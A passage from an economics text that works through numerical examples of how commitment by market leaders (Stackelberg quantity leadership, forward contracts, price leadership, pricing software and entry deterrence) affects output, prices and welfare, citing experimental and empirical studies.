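The gain is first-order, growing in proportion to h, while the cost is second-order, growing with the square of h. Withholding the first tonne costs almost nothing, because its buyer was barely willing to pay the price and the plant saves nearly that much by not making it. Later tonnes are worth much more to buyers than they cost to make, so withholding them loses more.

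When e is €5, withholding one tonne gains €2.50 and costs €0.75. Welfare is highest when the leader withholds 1.67 tonnes, and withholding more than 3.33 tonnes lowers it overall. The leader withholds 8.33 tonnes, so welfare falls by €31. If we looked only at the marginal effect at the starting point, we would wrongly predict a rise in welfare here, because that prediction holds only when the leader withholds less than 3.33 tonnes.

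When e is €25, the leader's most profitable amount happens to be the best for welfare that a leader in this position can choose. Even so, welfare rises only from €1,667 to €1,719, a quarter of the possible gain to the first best of €1,875. The gain is this small because the fringe replaces half of what the leader withholds, and does so at a higher cost.

A dirtier fringe would reduce the gain further. If the leader's cement causes e_L of harm per tonne and the fringe's causes e_F, the first-order gain per tonne withheld is e_L − e_F/2. The gain is zero if the fringe is twice as dirty as the leader, and beyond that point withholding increases pollution.

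All these figures compare the leader with a market of price-takers, so they combine two changes: one owner acquires market power, and that owner moves first. If the owner already had the first group but could not commit, it would treat the fringe's output as fixed. It would expect each extra tonne to lower the price by a full euro instead of 50 cents, so it would make only 20 tonnes, and the fringe would make 40. Compared with that outcome, commitment raises total output from 60 tonnes to 62.5 and changes welfare by 81.25 − 2.5e, which is positive when e is below €32.50. So when cement is clean, the same commitment lowers welfare if it replaces a market of price-takers and raises welfare if it replaces an owner who cannot commit.

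### Buchanan's polluting monopolist

James Buchanan made the best-known argument of this kind in 1969. The textbook remedy for pollution is a tax equal to the harm it causes. Buchanan pointed out that a monopolist already produces less than a competitive industry would, so the tax can push its output further below the best level and reduce welfare.

For example, suppose that in the cement market e is €25 and a single monopolist owns both groups of plants. The best output is 50 tonnes. Without a tax, the monopolist makes 40 tonnes and charges €60, while its marginal cost is €20. The €40 markup exceeds the €25 harm, leaving a wedge of €15, so producing more cement would raise welfare. A tax of €25 instead cuts output to 30 tonnes. In the table, welfare includes the tax revenue.

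| | No tax | Tax of €25 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| All plants taking the price as given | 1,667 | 1,875 |
| One monopolist | 1,800 | 1,575 |

The tax achieves the first best in the competitive market but lowers welfare in the monopolised one. Without a tax, welfare is higher under monopoly than under competition. If e were €5, however, welfare would be lower under monopoly, at €2,600 against €3,000.

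### Oil as a test

In *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2024) applied Buchanan's argument to OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states. They used cost and output records for oil fields worldwide from 1970 to 2021 and engineering estimates of emissions by country. They then simulated a competitive industry that pumps the cheapest available oil first, and compared its emissions with actual emissions.

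The real industry emitted 67.7 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide. Asker and colleagues estimate the present value of the avoided damage at $4,073 billion, using a social cost of carbon (the harm done by one more tonne) of $250 in 2021. That averages about $60 per tonne avoided, the figure given in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Environmental Benefits of OPEC’s Collusive Behavior* (2025).

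The fringe offset part of the gain, much as in the cement market. Lower output alone was worth $5,586 billion, but producers outside OPEC filled some of the gap with dirtier oil, which cost $1,512 billion. The difference is modest, with a barrel of Saudi oil emitting about 0.54 tonnes over its life, against 0.57 for an American barrel and 0.63 for a Canadian one. More than 80 per cent of the emissions come from burning the fuel, and those are much the same wherever the oil came from.

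Whether the net effect is positive depends on which losses we set against the climate gain. Earlier work by three of the researchers put the cost of using expensive fields before cheap ones at $916 billion. The climate gain exceeds that if carbon costs more than about $56 a tonne on the study's scale. But UCLA Economics' *The Economic Cost of OPEC's Control of Global Oil* describes work in progress by Asker and coauthors that put the cartel's total economic cost at $5.7 trillion for 1970 to 2014. If we take that figure at face value, the climate gain would exceed it only if carbon cost more than roughly $350 a tonne, though the periods differ. The 2024 study cites a later estimate of the total and concludes that the climate gain is substantially larger.

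The simulated industry is free of every distortion, including taxes and subsidies, so not all of the saving is due to OPEC. The cartel also mainly delays emissions, because oil left in the ground today can be pumped later. The study covers only oil, so if expensive oil leads power stations to burn more coal, the welfare sum should also include the extra coal, with its own negative wedge.

### Markets that start out distorted

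Bhagwati, Ramaswami and Srinivasan (1969), in *Domestic Distortions, Tariffs, and the Theory of Optimum Subsidy*, argued that a small amount of any policy that shifts a distorted activity in the right direction is better than no policy. The policy's gain is first-order, while the loss from the new distortion it creates is only second-order.

Bhagwati (1969), in *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare*, sets out the formula behind this for a country that trades at fixed world prices. In units of the other good, a small change in policy alters welfare by

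(p_f − p_t)dX + (p_c − p_f)dC,

where X is home production of a good, C is home consumption, p_f is its world price, p_t its true marginal cost to society and p_c what consumers would pay for one more unit. Suppose that making the good benefits other local producers, so that p_t is below p_f and output is too low. A production subsidy is the best remedy because it acts on X alone. A small tariff also helps. It encourages home production, and the harm from discouraging consumption is second-order at first. A tax on consumption does nothing for production when world prices are fixed, so a small one brings no gain and a larger one makes things worse. A commitment that leaves the distorted activity unchanged fails in the same way, however impressive it looks.

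Lipsey objects that the rule applies only where the policy introduces a distortion that was previously zero, and that real markets without any distortion are hard to find. Suppose that the cement market already has a sales tax of €10 a tonne. Each group then makes 30 tonnes, and buyers value the last one at €10 more than it cost to produce. The wedge for both groups is 10 − e, and the first tonne that the leader withholds changes welfare by (e − 10)/2. If e is €5, even the smallest withholding now lowers welfare, although it raised welfare when there was no tax.

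This means that a small dose does not always help, but the formula still holds because it uses the net wedge in each activity, from all sources together. Bhagwati reached a similar result for existing distortions. If an economy has only one distortion, each reduction in it raises welfare (apart from complications with goods that people buy less of as they get richer). If there is a second distortion, reducing the first may not raise welfare. In his example, a tariff protects an industry that benefits other producers. Cutting the tariff helps consumers but shrinks an industry that was already too small, so welfare can rise or fall, and the direction can change as the cuts continue.

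### Where the test can mislead

The formula is exact only for tiny changes. A larger commitment changes the wedges, so a better estimate multiplies each change in quantity by the average of the wedge before and after. In the clean cement market, the leader's wedge goes from zero to €12.50 as it withholds 8.33 tonnes. Multiplying the average wedge of €6.25 by 8.33 gives the loss of €52. The estimate is exact here because the curves are straight lines and the fringe's response stays at one half. Kleven shows that for large reforms we also need to know how the responses themselves change, and doubts that economists will agree on those changes, since they barely agree on the responses.

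Averages don't help when the market has several equilibria, as in Rangan's housing district. A commitment can then move the market from one equilibrium to another, and the slope at the starting point gives no information about the new equilibrium.

The sign of the welfare effect can depend on how much weight each group's gains and losses receive. When e is €25, the leader's commitment raises total welfare by €52. The owners of the plants gain €217, more than two-thirds of it going to the fringe, while the neighbours gain €104 and the buyers lose €269. The commitment therefore lowers weighted welfare if a euro to the owners counts for less than about 76 cents to the others. The same problem arises on a much larger scale with oil. Asker and colleagues do not assess the transfer of wealth from oil-consuming to oil-producing countries, and they say that their results are not an argument for OPEC.

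Wedges are often harder to measure than responses. A tax rate is public, but the harm from a tonne of cement has to be estimated. Kleven gives the example of high earners. Economists can estimate reasonably well how high earners respond to taxes, but they agree much less about what share of the extra work is unproductive and only wins income at other people's expense. That unproductive share is part of the wedge.

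It often helps to ask how large the unknown wedge would have to be to change the answer. In the cement market, we only need to know whether e is above €12.50. Suppose the evidence suggests that e is equally likely to be anywhere between €5 and €25. For a commitment of fixed size, the welfare effect rises linearly with e, so we can use the average, €15, which gives an expected gain of about €10. That gain is small compared with the possible loss of €31, so it would be worth getting a better estimate of the harm before anyone encouraged the leader to go ahead.

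## Commitment to quantity when sellers are few

The leader in the cement market held back output because every other plant took the price as given, so only the leader gained from pushing the price up. In a market with a few large sellers, each already holds back output, and a seller who can commit first usually produces more than it otherwise would.

Economists have two standard models of markets where a few sellers compete by choosing quantities. In Cournot competition, sellers choose their quantities at the same time, and the price settles at the level where buyers take the whole amount. In Stackelberg competition, a leader chooses its quantity first, and the followers choose theirs after observing it.

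### One leader and one follower

Suppose two firms sell the same product, buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q euros, and each unit costs €10 to make. If the firms produce x and y units, each earns a margin of 90 − x − y euros per unit. A firm that treats its rival's output x as fixed earns the most by producing y = (90 − x)/2. Under Cournot competition, both firms choose their output this way, so each makes 30 units.

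If one firm commits to its quantity first, its rival still replies with (90 − x)/2, but the leader can foresee this reply. Substituting it into the margin gives the leader a profit of x(90 − x)/2, which is highest at 45 units. The follower then produces 22.5 units.

| | First firm | Second firm | Total output | Price | Welfare | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot | 30 | 30 | 60 | €40 | 3,600 | 5,000 |
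| Stackelberg | 45 | 22.5 | 67.5 | €32.50 | 3,797 | 5,556 |
| First best | | | 90 | €10 | 4,050 | |

When each firm makes 30 units, neither would expand on its own. One more unit would earn a margin of €30, but it would also lower the price by €1 on the 30 units the firm already sells, so the firm would gain nothing. A leader's extra unit lowers the price by only 50 cents, because the follower responds by making half a unit less. The leader still earns about €30 on the extra unit and loses only €15 on its other sales.

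The welfare effect follows from the formula in the previous section. Both firms' units have the same wedge, the price minus €10, and each unit the leader adds displaces half a unit of the follower's, so it raises welfare by half the wedge. Total output rises by 7.5 units and the wedge averages €26.25 over that increase, so welfare rises by €197. Buyers gain €478 and the leader €113, while the follower loses €394.

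The last column of the table is the concentration index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. It runs from near 0 in a market of tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly, and competition authorities often treat a rise as a warning sign. Here the HHI rises because the leader's share has grown from a half to two-thirds. Welfare rises too, because with equal and constant costs it depends only on total output, which has also grown. Three Cournot firms would have an HHI of only 3,333 but would also make 67.5 units in this market, with the same welfare, so letting one of two firms move first helps buyers here as much as adding a third competitor would.

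### More output than whom?

Whether Stackelberg leadership raises or lowers output depends on the market it is compared with. Rangan, whose small developers are price-takers, writes that in standard models the leader's advantage typically lowers welfare by restricting output. Ino and Matsumura (2015), in *Welfare-Improving Effect of a Small Number of Followers in a Stackelberg Model*, write that Stackelberg competition yields more output than Cournot competition under moderate conditions. In our example, price-takers with a cost of €10 would have made 90 units. A market with one leader and one follower makes 22.5 units fewer than that, but 7.5 more than two Cournot rivals. Output with the cement leader also fell between two such benchmarks.

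Whether a leader's commitment raises welfare depends on what the market would look like without it. If one of two established producers announces a large new plant, the alternative is probably Cournot competition, and the announcement is likely to lower prices. But if a firm has first bought up dozens of small growers, the alternative is a market where those growers still compete, and the firm's early planting makes up for only some of the damage from the buyouts. An advocate for the firm will prefer the Cournot comparison because it makes the commitment look better.

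### Several leaders and several followers

Andrew Daughety extended the model in 1990 to m leaders, who choose together, and n followers, who choose together after seeing what the leaders have done. Let X be the leaders' total output. Each follower makes (90 − X)/(n + 1), and the margin on every unit comes out at the same number. A leader who makes x units therefore earns

x(90 − X)/(n + 1).

Adding followers reduces this profit by the same proportion at every x, so it does not change which x makes the profit largest. A single leader makes 45 units whether it faces one follower or fifty. *Stackelberg Independence* (2019) calls this property Stackelberg independence. With linear demand and constant costs, an outsider who sees the leader's output can double it to find the competitive quantity, and later compare the market's total with that quantity.

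With m leaders, each makes 90/(m + 1). Together they leave a fraction 1/(m + 1) of the competitive quantity unserved, and the followers in turn leave 1/(n + 1) of what remains. For any demand P = a − Q and cost c, total output is

(a − c) · [1 − 1/((m + 1)(n + 1))].

For a given number of firms, the product (m + 1)(n + 1) is largest when half of them lead. With ten firms, a = 100 and c = 10:

| Leaders | Followers | Output | Welfare | HHI |
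|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 81.8 | 4,017 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 9 | 85.5 | 4,040 | 3,019 |
| 5 | 5 | 87.5 | 4,047 | 1,510 |
| 9 | 1 | 85.5 | 4,040 | 1,025 |
| 10 | 0 | 81.8 | 4,017 | 1,000 |

If all ten firms lead, no followers remain to respond to them, and the outcome is the same as Cournot. With five leaders, the ten firms produce as much as 35 Cournot firms would. The markets in the second and fourth rows have identical output and welfare, yet the concentration index is almost three times as high in one of them, so the index can mislead as a guide to welfare. The gains from leadership are small here because ten Cournot firms already come within 1 per cent of the highest possible welfare, and leadership matters most where there are two or three sellers.

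Leaders earn more than they would under Cournot competition only if there are few of them. Under Cournot competition, each of the ten firms earns €67. A lone leader earns €203 and its followers €20 each. With three leaders, each leader earns €63, less than if nobody had led, and with five, each earns €38.

In the same model, a merger can raise output. If two of ten Cournot firms merge and the merged firm becomes a leader, the merger is profitable and output rises from 81.8 to 85, even though the market has one fewer competitor. If the merged firm remains an ordinary Cournot seller, output falls to 81. If the market already has a leader and it buys a follower, output falls from 85.5 to 85. The gain in the first case comes entirely from the assumption that merging turns a firm into a leader. *Mergers, welfare, and concentration* also argues against inferring a lenient merger policy from the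 model, because a merger's effects depend on how firms behave before and after it, as well as on the number of firms lost.

Firms might also move one after another, each seeing all the earlier choices. Badev, Pavlov and Zlatanov (2026), in *Equilibrium in the Canonical Stackelberg Triopoly via Response Functions and Fixed-Point Theory*, compare such a chain with Cournot competition when costs are linear or quadratic, and find that total output is higher in the chain for any number of firms. In our example each firm takes half of what its predecessors left, so three firms make 45, 22.5 and 11.25 units, a total of 78.75, compared with 67.5 for three Cournot firms. The first mover earns more than the firms that follow it. However, its profit of €506 is the same as it would have earned under Cournot competition, and in a chain of four or more firms it earns less than it would under Cournot.

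All of this assumes that everyone knows the demand. Badev and colleagues cite Cumbul (2021), where firms have private information about demand and the comparison can reverse, with sequential competition giving lower expected output and welfare than Cournot competition. A follower who sees a large early output may take it as a sign that demand is strong and expand, so a leader who anticipates this has a reason to produce less.

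### When one more unit costs more than the last

So far, welfare has not depended on which firm produces each unit. It does when each firm's marginal cost rises with its own output. Leadership then splits production unevenly, which caused most of the loss in the clean cement market.

Suppose ten firms face the demand P = 100 − Q, and each pays 0.2x² plus a fixed cost of €20 to make x units. Under Cournot competition, each firm makes 8.8 units. If one firm commits to its quantity first, it makes 20.1 units and each follower makes 7.7. Total output rises from 87.7 to 89.2 units, but welfare falls from about €4,571 to €4,555.

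The extra output would have been worth €12 if the firms had shared it equally, but the unequal split costs €28. The leader's last unit costs €8 to make, while any follower could have made another for about €3.

The leader's first extra unit still raises welfare, by about €1.20. Welfare peaks when the leader makes 11.4 units and falls back to the Cournot level at 14. The leader goes on to 20.1 because it gains by taking sales from its followers and ignores their lost profit. Like the cement leader who withheld too much, it moves output in the right direction at first but goes too far.

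Ino and Matsumura show that the outcome depends on how many firms lead. They compare two small departures from Cournot competition, one that turns a few firms into leaders and one that turns a few into followers. A few followers always raise welfare under their assumptions, which are fairly general. A few leaders may raise or lower it. Their formulas give these figures for the ten firms:

| Leaders | Output | Welfare |
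|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.7 | 4,571 |
| 1 | 89.2 | 4,555 |
| 4 | 91.7 | 4,566 |
| 5 | 92.1 | 4,574 |
| 8 | 91.9 | 4,592 |
| 9 | 90.8 | 4,591 |

A lone leader takes on the whole expansion, more than doubling its output, so its costs climb. With nine leaders and one follower, each leader can influence only one firm and shares that influence with eight others, so it expands by just 0.6 units. Because the extra output is spread across nine firms, their marginal costs barely rise, and the one firm that cuts back is too small a part of the market to matter much. With linear demand and quadratic costs of this kind, the best number of leaders is always more than half the firms, compared with exactly half when marginal cost is constant.

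The total number of firms matters as well. With the cost curve used here, a single leader raises welfare if there are up to five firms and lowers it if there are six or more. Followers who are numerous compete hard with each other already, so the leader's expansion adds little to total output and mostly moves production to a more expensive place. (These results hold the number of firms fixed. Where followers can enter freely, Ino and Matsumura (2012), in *How Many Firms Should Be Leaders?*, find that leadership raises both welfare and concentration however many firms lead.)

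Ino and Matsumura draw a lesson for competition authorities from the case of a single follower. A newcomer to broadband internet, for example, may complain that incumbents, who committed their capacity by wiring homes earlier, behave aggressively. In the model, stopping the incumbents would lower welfare and hurt buyers in particular, because buyers receive the whole welfare gain from having a few followers, while total profits fall. The argument is sound if the newcomer stays in the market, but authorities often worry that it won't.

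Firms' costs can also differ from the start. If one of the two sellers in the earlier example has its cost raised to €30 a unit while the other's stays at €10, welfare under Cournot competition is €3,044. Welfare rises to €3,522 if the low-cost firm leads. It falls to €3,022 if the high-cost firm leads, even though total output rises from 53.3 to 57.5, because each unit the high-cost firm adds displaces half a unit from a rival whose wedge is more than twice as large. Ino and Matsumura note the same tendency and say it is hard to find a neater condition for it. For a particular market, though, the two wedges and the follower's response are enough to check whether a small increase in the leader's output from the Cournot level raises welfare. Here the effect per unit is 16.7 − ½ · 36.7, which is slightly negative.

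### Forward contracts: when every seller can commit

In these models, the modeler assigns the roles of leader and follower, but in many commodity markets any seller can commit by selling part of its output in advance. It does so through a forward contract, which sets the price and quantity now for a later delivery. Buyers and sellers usually sign these contracts to protect themselves against price swings, but Blaise Allaz and Jean-Luc Vila showed in 1993 that the contracts also change how sellers compete.

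A firm that has sold some units forward no longer loses anything on those units when the price drops, so it has less reason to hold back output and will produce more. A rival that sees the contract expects this and produces less. In the duopoly where the margin is 90 − x − y, a firm that has sold f₁ units forward, and whose rival has sold f₂, produces (90 + 2f₁ − f₂)/3.

Suppose only one firm sells forward. Its best choice is 22.5 units, which leads it to produce 45 in all and its rival 22.5. This is exactly the Stackelberg outcome, without anyone having the right to move first. But the rival can sell forward too, and each firm's best choice is then 18 units. Both produce 36, and they are worse off than if forward trading did not exist:

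| Who sells forward | Output | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 900 | 900 | 3,600 |
| Only the first | 67.5 | 1,013 | 506 | 3,797 |
| Both | 72 | 648 | 648 | 3,888 |

Welfare is higher than with a single leader, and the HHI stays at 5,000. Allaz and Vila also found that if the firms can trade forward repeatedly before they produce, output approaches the competitive level of 90 units as the number of trading rounds grows. A regulator may therefore do better to open a forward market than to favor one leader, because forward trading spreads the expansion over all the sellers and avoids the uneven production that Ino and Matsumura worry about.

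The benefit can disappear if a leader is already present. *On the Inefficiency of Forward Markets in Leader-Follower Competition* (Cai, Agarwal and Wierman, 2016) studies electricity markets, where sellers trade as much as 95 per cent of output forward and some plants adjust their output much more slowly than others. An oil or coal plant may be able to change its output by only 1 to 7 megawatts a minute, compared with 50 for a gas plant. The slow plant has to choose its output early and so becomes a leader. The fast plants follow, but they have limited capacity and can sell forward while the leader is choosing.

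In a market with one leader and two followers, the margin is again 90 minus total output. If each follower can make at most 20 units and there is no forward market, the leader makes 45 units and the followers 15 each, for a total of 75. If the followers can sell forward, they commit to so much output that each makes its full 20 units. The leader then makes only 25, so the total drops to 65 and welfare falls by €200.

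The leader had been producing 45 units because each one led the followers to produce less. Once the followers are producing at full capacity, a moderate change in the leader's output no longer changes theirs, so the leader behaves like a monopolist over the remaining 50 units of demand. Its profit falls from €675 to €625, while each follower's profit rises from €225 to €500.

The result depends on capacity. If each follower could make 40 units, forward sales would raise total output from 75 to 78.75, as Allaz and Vila's argument suggests. With a capacity of 20, forward sales do harm when demand, measured as the competitive quantity, is between 80 and about 95 units. Above that range, the followers run at capacity with or without a forward market. Between about 71 and 80, the model has no equilibrium in which the two followers behave alike. The harmful range is narrow in this example, but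 Cai and colleagues find that the loss from forward trading stays above zero even with many followers.

### What people do in experiments

In the models, leaders expect followers to respond by producing less. Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann tested whether followers do this in *Stackelberg Beats Cournot* (2001). Participants played firms in a duopoly with a price of 30 − Q, where Q is total output, and a cost of 6 per unit. Some pairs chose quantities at the same time. In others, one player chose first and the second saw that choice before choosing. The experimenters ran each kind of market both with partners who changed every round and with fixed pairs.

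In theory, two firms under Cournot competition make 8 units each, which achieves 89 per cent of the highest possible welfare. If one firm leads, it should make 12 units and the follower 6, which achieves 94 per cent. If the two firms colluded, they would make 6 each.

Markets with a leader produced more and were more efficient, whether players changed partners or kept the same one. With changing partners, Cournot pairs stayed close to the predicted output. Fixed pairs colluded to some extent, as in earlier experiments, but less in markets with a leader. Having one seller move first can therefore also affect welfare by making it harder for two sellers to keep prices up together.

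The split between the players was less lopsided than the theory predicts. Leaders tended to make fewer than 12 units, and followers often responded to a large output by making more than was most profitable for them. When the leader makes 12 units and the follower 6, the leader earns 72 and the follower 36. If the follower makes 8 instead, its profit falls by 4 to 32, while the leader's falls by 24 to 48. A follower who resents the unequal division can therefore punish the leader while losing little, because a small deviation from its best reply barely reduces its own profit.

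In a fixed pair, a follower can gain from punishing the leader, who may choose a smaller quantity in the next round. A follower who will never knowingly meet the same leader again cannot gain this way, so punishment there looks more like a dislike of unfair shares. Company managers who answer to shareholders may be less willing to give up profit to punish unfairness, though they do meet the same rivals year after year. Punishment also affects welfare, because a follower who refuses to give way adds to total output, while a leader who fears that follower produces less.

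*Competition with Forward Contracts* (Brandts, Pezanis-Christou and Schram, 2003) reports a similar test of forward trading at the University of Amsterdam. Groups of three producers with steeply rising costs played 25 rounds. In some groups, the producers could first sell forward to two traders, who bid against each other for the whole amount and then resold it. Other groups had a fourth producer instead of a forward market. When the producers competed in quantities, the theory predicted a total output of 43 units with three producers, 45 with three producers and a forward market, and 49 with four producers.

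Average output over the last ten rounds was close to these predictions, and prices were lower with a forward market. A forward market also lowered prices in a second set of groups, where producers submitted a minimum price for each unit, as generators do in many electricity markets. Adding a fourth producer raised output even further.

Brandts and colleagues report that the forward market nevertheless did better on efficiency, but this result depends on their measure, which divides the surplus by the most that the same number of producers could have achieved. Three producers with a forward market are predicted to reach 98.4 per cent of a possible 55,488, and four producers without one 97.7 per cent of a possible 60,788. The total surplus is about 4,800 higher with the fourth producer, because the extra plant lets the others avoid producing their most expensive units. Whether a regulator should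 prefer a new competitor to a forward market depends on the cost of building that plant, which the experiment leaves out.

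## Commitment to price, and commitment that keeps rivals out

In a market with a few large sellers, a leader that commits to a quantity usually raises total output, and buyers gain. But hotels, petrol stations and online shops post a price and serve whoever comes. When one of them commits to a price first, it sets a higher price than it otherwise would, its rivals raise theirs too, and buyers lose.

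### A leader that raises its price

Suppose two roasters sell different brands of coffee. Each sells 100 − 2p + r packs, where p is its own price in euros and r is its rival's, and production costs nothing. A roaster that raises its price by €1 sells two fewer packs, and its rival sells one more.

A roaster that treats its rival's price r as fixed earns the most by charging p = 25 + r/4. If the two roasters choose at the same time, each charges €33.33. A leader can foresee the follower's reply, so its profit becomes p(125 − 1.75p), which is highest at a price of €35.71. The follower then charges €33.93.

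| | First roaster's price | Second roaster's price | First roaster's profit | Second roaster's profit | Buyers' surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose together | €33.33 | €33.33 | 2,222 | 2,222 | 4,444 | 8,889 |
| First roaster leads | €35.71 | €33.93 | 2,232 | 2,302 | 4,251 | 8,785 |
| Cartel | €50 | €50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 7,500 |

At €33.33, neither roaster gains by raising its price alone. A €1 increase loses it two sales, and the extra euro on each pack it still sells only makes up for that loss. When a leader raises its price by €1, the follower raises its own by 25 cents, which returns a quarter of a sale to the leader, worth about €8.

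The leader sells 4.2 fewer packs and the follower 1.2 more. Buyers value each pack at about €34 more than it costs to make, so welfare falls by €104. Price leadership would raise welfare here only if each pack did more than about €35 of harm to outsiders, as cement did to its neighbours in the earlier example.

Prices are normally strategic complements and quantities strategic substitutes, a distinction Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer drew in *Multimarket Oligopoly* in 1985. In either case the leader wants its rival to compete less fiercely, which it achieves by producing more when firms choose quantities and by charging more when they choose prices. Gal-Or showed in the same year that the first mover typically does better than the second when best replies slope downward, and worse when they slope upward. In the coffee market, the follower earns more than the leader because it can undercut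 the leader's high price, so each roaster would rather go second.

Dorothea Kübler and Wieland Müller tested this with 120 students in Berlin. Hildenbrand (2010), in *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?*, found no other experiment on the question. When players changed partners, median prices in the last five rounds matched the theory, whether players chose simultaneously or in sequence. Leaders charged more on average than followers and earned less. Followers have less reason for resentment here than in the quantity experiments, because price leadership leaves both firms better off than simultaneous choice. Hildenbrand still thought one experiment was not enough to count as evidence for the theory, partly because players lost little by choosing a price near the best one.

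Going second may be an advantage even when theory predicts none. In *Competing for market shares*, Hörtnagl, Kerschbamer and Stracke (2019) had pairs of students spend money to win shares of a prize of 144 tokens, much as firms advertise against each other in a market of fixed size. In theory, each player spends 36 and earns 36, whatever the order. When pairs played once, first movers earned 11 on average and second movers 45, while players who chose simultaneously earned 38. Most first movers spent less than 36, apparently hoping the other would also hold back, and nearly all of their opponents outspent them. The experiment had no prices, but its first movers took a risk similar to a price leader's, since both depend on a rival's restraint.

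### Software that ties a seller's hands

A price is hard to commit to because it is easy to change. Once the follower has chosen €33.93, the leader in the coffee market would like to cut its price to €33.48. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, argue that software can provide the commitment. Firms write a rule that sets prices automatically in response to rivals, and they rewrite the rule much less often than it changes the prices.

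A rule that always undercuts a rival can still raise prices. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives the example of a retailer whose software always undercuts a rival by $3. Suppose one of the roasters adopts the same rule with a €3 gap. Because the software follows every price change the other roaster makes, that roaster can no longer win customers from its rival by cutting its price, and it loses only one sale instead of two when it raises its price by €1. It therefore charges €48.50, and the roaster using the software charges €45.50. Both roasters earn more, but buyers' surplus falls from €4,444 to €2,816 and welfare falls to €7,784.

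Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, separate pricing software's commitment to a rule over many periods from its speed, which lets a firm react before its rival can change its price again. The rival in their model has no software and cares only about its profit in the current period, which rules out an ordinary cartel. The table gives their linear example with zero costs. The last column follows from their demand formula.

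| What the software provides | Price of the firm with software | Rival's price | Profit of the firm with software | Rival's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 2.11 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 2.11 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Cartel, for comparison | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

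The firm with software is an ordinary price leader if it has only commitment, and the follower if it has only speed. With both, it can threaten its rival. The software charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise immediately switches to whatever price is most profitable against the rival's. The rival complies because its best deviation would earn it 0.76, no more than it earns by complying. Buyers end up slightly worse off than under a cartel, and the rival gains almost nothing.

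These figures are for software that reacts instantly and that its owner hardly ever rewrites. With full commitment, the firm earns more than its share of cartel profits once its software can respond for roughly half of each period. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that does not understand the threat and only experiments with its own price and watches its profit. Under some conditions, the software can still push that rival's price above the competitive level by making each price cut look unrewarding.

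Prices can rise even if the software contains no built-in threat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes a model by Arunachaleswaran and coauthors in which a leader adopts a "no-regret" algorithm, one that in the long run does about as well as the best fixed price would have. If the follower chooses nearly the best response to that algorithm, prices end up above the competitive level.

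Firms may also choose how fast their software learns. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms that start with high prices and whose software gradually moves towards a low price, which is always more profitable in the short run. When the firms' actions are strategic complements, software that cuts prices quickly makes the rival's software cut sooner too, so each firm may prefer software that learns slowly. Prices eventually reach the competitive level, but buyers pay more until then, so a regulator cannot judge the effect on buyers from the final price alone.

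Evidence from real markets is less clear-cut than the theory. For their 2023 article, Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of allergy drugs at five large American online retailers over about a year and a half. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one did so daily and two weekly. The two fastest reacted to price changes by the slowest, and one of them made 34 per cent more price changes than usual in the three days after such a change. The weekly retailers charged about 30 per cent more than the fastest one for identical products. This fits the prediction for speed without long commitment, that the faster firm charges less, but the retailers also differ in ways unrelated to software. In a model that Brown and MacKay fitted to these data, average prices are 5 per cent higher, profits 10 per cent higher and consumer surplus 4 per cent lower than under simultaneous pricing.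 Because the model assumes the mechanism, these figures estimate the size of its effect but cannot confirm that it exists.

Studies of petrol stations come closer to a test. According to Brown and MacKay, Assad and coauthors found that German stations that adopted pricing software changed prices more often and charged more. An earlier version of that study found higher prices only where both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software, which suggests collusion or mutual commitment rather than leadership by one firm. By contrast, a study of Amazon by Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao found lower prices in categories where pricing software was common and shoppers considered few options. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports that they repeatedly ran nearly 2,400 product searches.

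In a laboratory, experimenters can observe pricing rules directly. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, asked participants to build a pricing rule on a dashboard like those that online sellers use. Each rule then competed with another participant's for 50 periods without revision. Most changes to the dashboard, such as adding warnings about price wars or ready-made strategies, raised prices. Average prices were highest with a ready-made rule that responded in kind to the rival's moves. When large language models designed the rules instead, models that reason step by step reached higher prices than the human participants. Buyers in this experiment always bought one unit, so higher prices moved money from buyers to sellers without changing welfare. In markets where people buy less when prices rise, welfare would fall.

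### Why a market can attract too many firms

A commitment can also affect how many firms compete. More competitors mean lower prices, but each one adds an entry cost that society bears. In 1986, Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed that free entry can bring in too many firms, because a new firm counts all its sales as a gain, even those it takes from existing firms. Economists call this effect business stealing.

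Suppose again that buyers take Q units at a price of 100 − Q and that each unit costs €10, but that each firm must now also pay €200 to enter. With n Cournot firms, each earns 8,100/(n + 1)² before its entry cost. A fifth firm enters because it would earn €225, but a sixth stays out because it would earn only about €165.

The fifth firm sells 15 units, but the other four sell 12 fewer in total, so output rises by only three. Those three units add about €50 to welfare, but entry costs €200. Welfare would be highest with two Cournot firms. Mukherjee (2010), in *Social efficiency of entry with market leaders*, notes that preventing excessive entry was a guiding principle of Japanese industrial policy after the Second World War.

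### Keeping every rival out

Now suppose one firm commits to producing x units before the others decide whether to enter. A single entrant's best reply is to produce (90 − x)/2 units, which earns it the square of that number in euros. Entry is not profitable once this falls to €200, which happens when x is about 61.7.

| | Output | Price | Buyers' surplus | Profits after entry costs | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
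| Monopolist that no one can challenge | 45 | €55 | 1,013 | 1,825 | 2,838 |
| Two Cournot firms | 60 | €40 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
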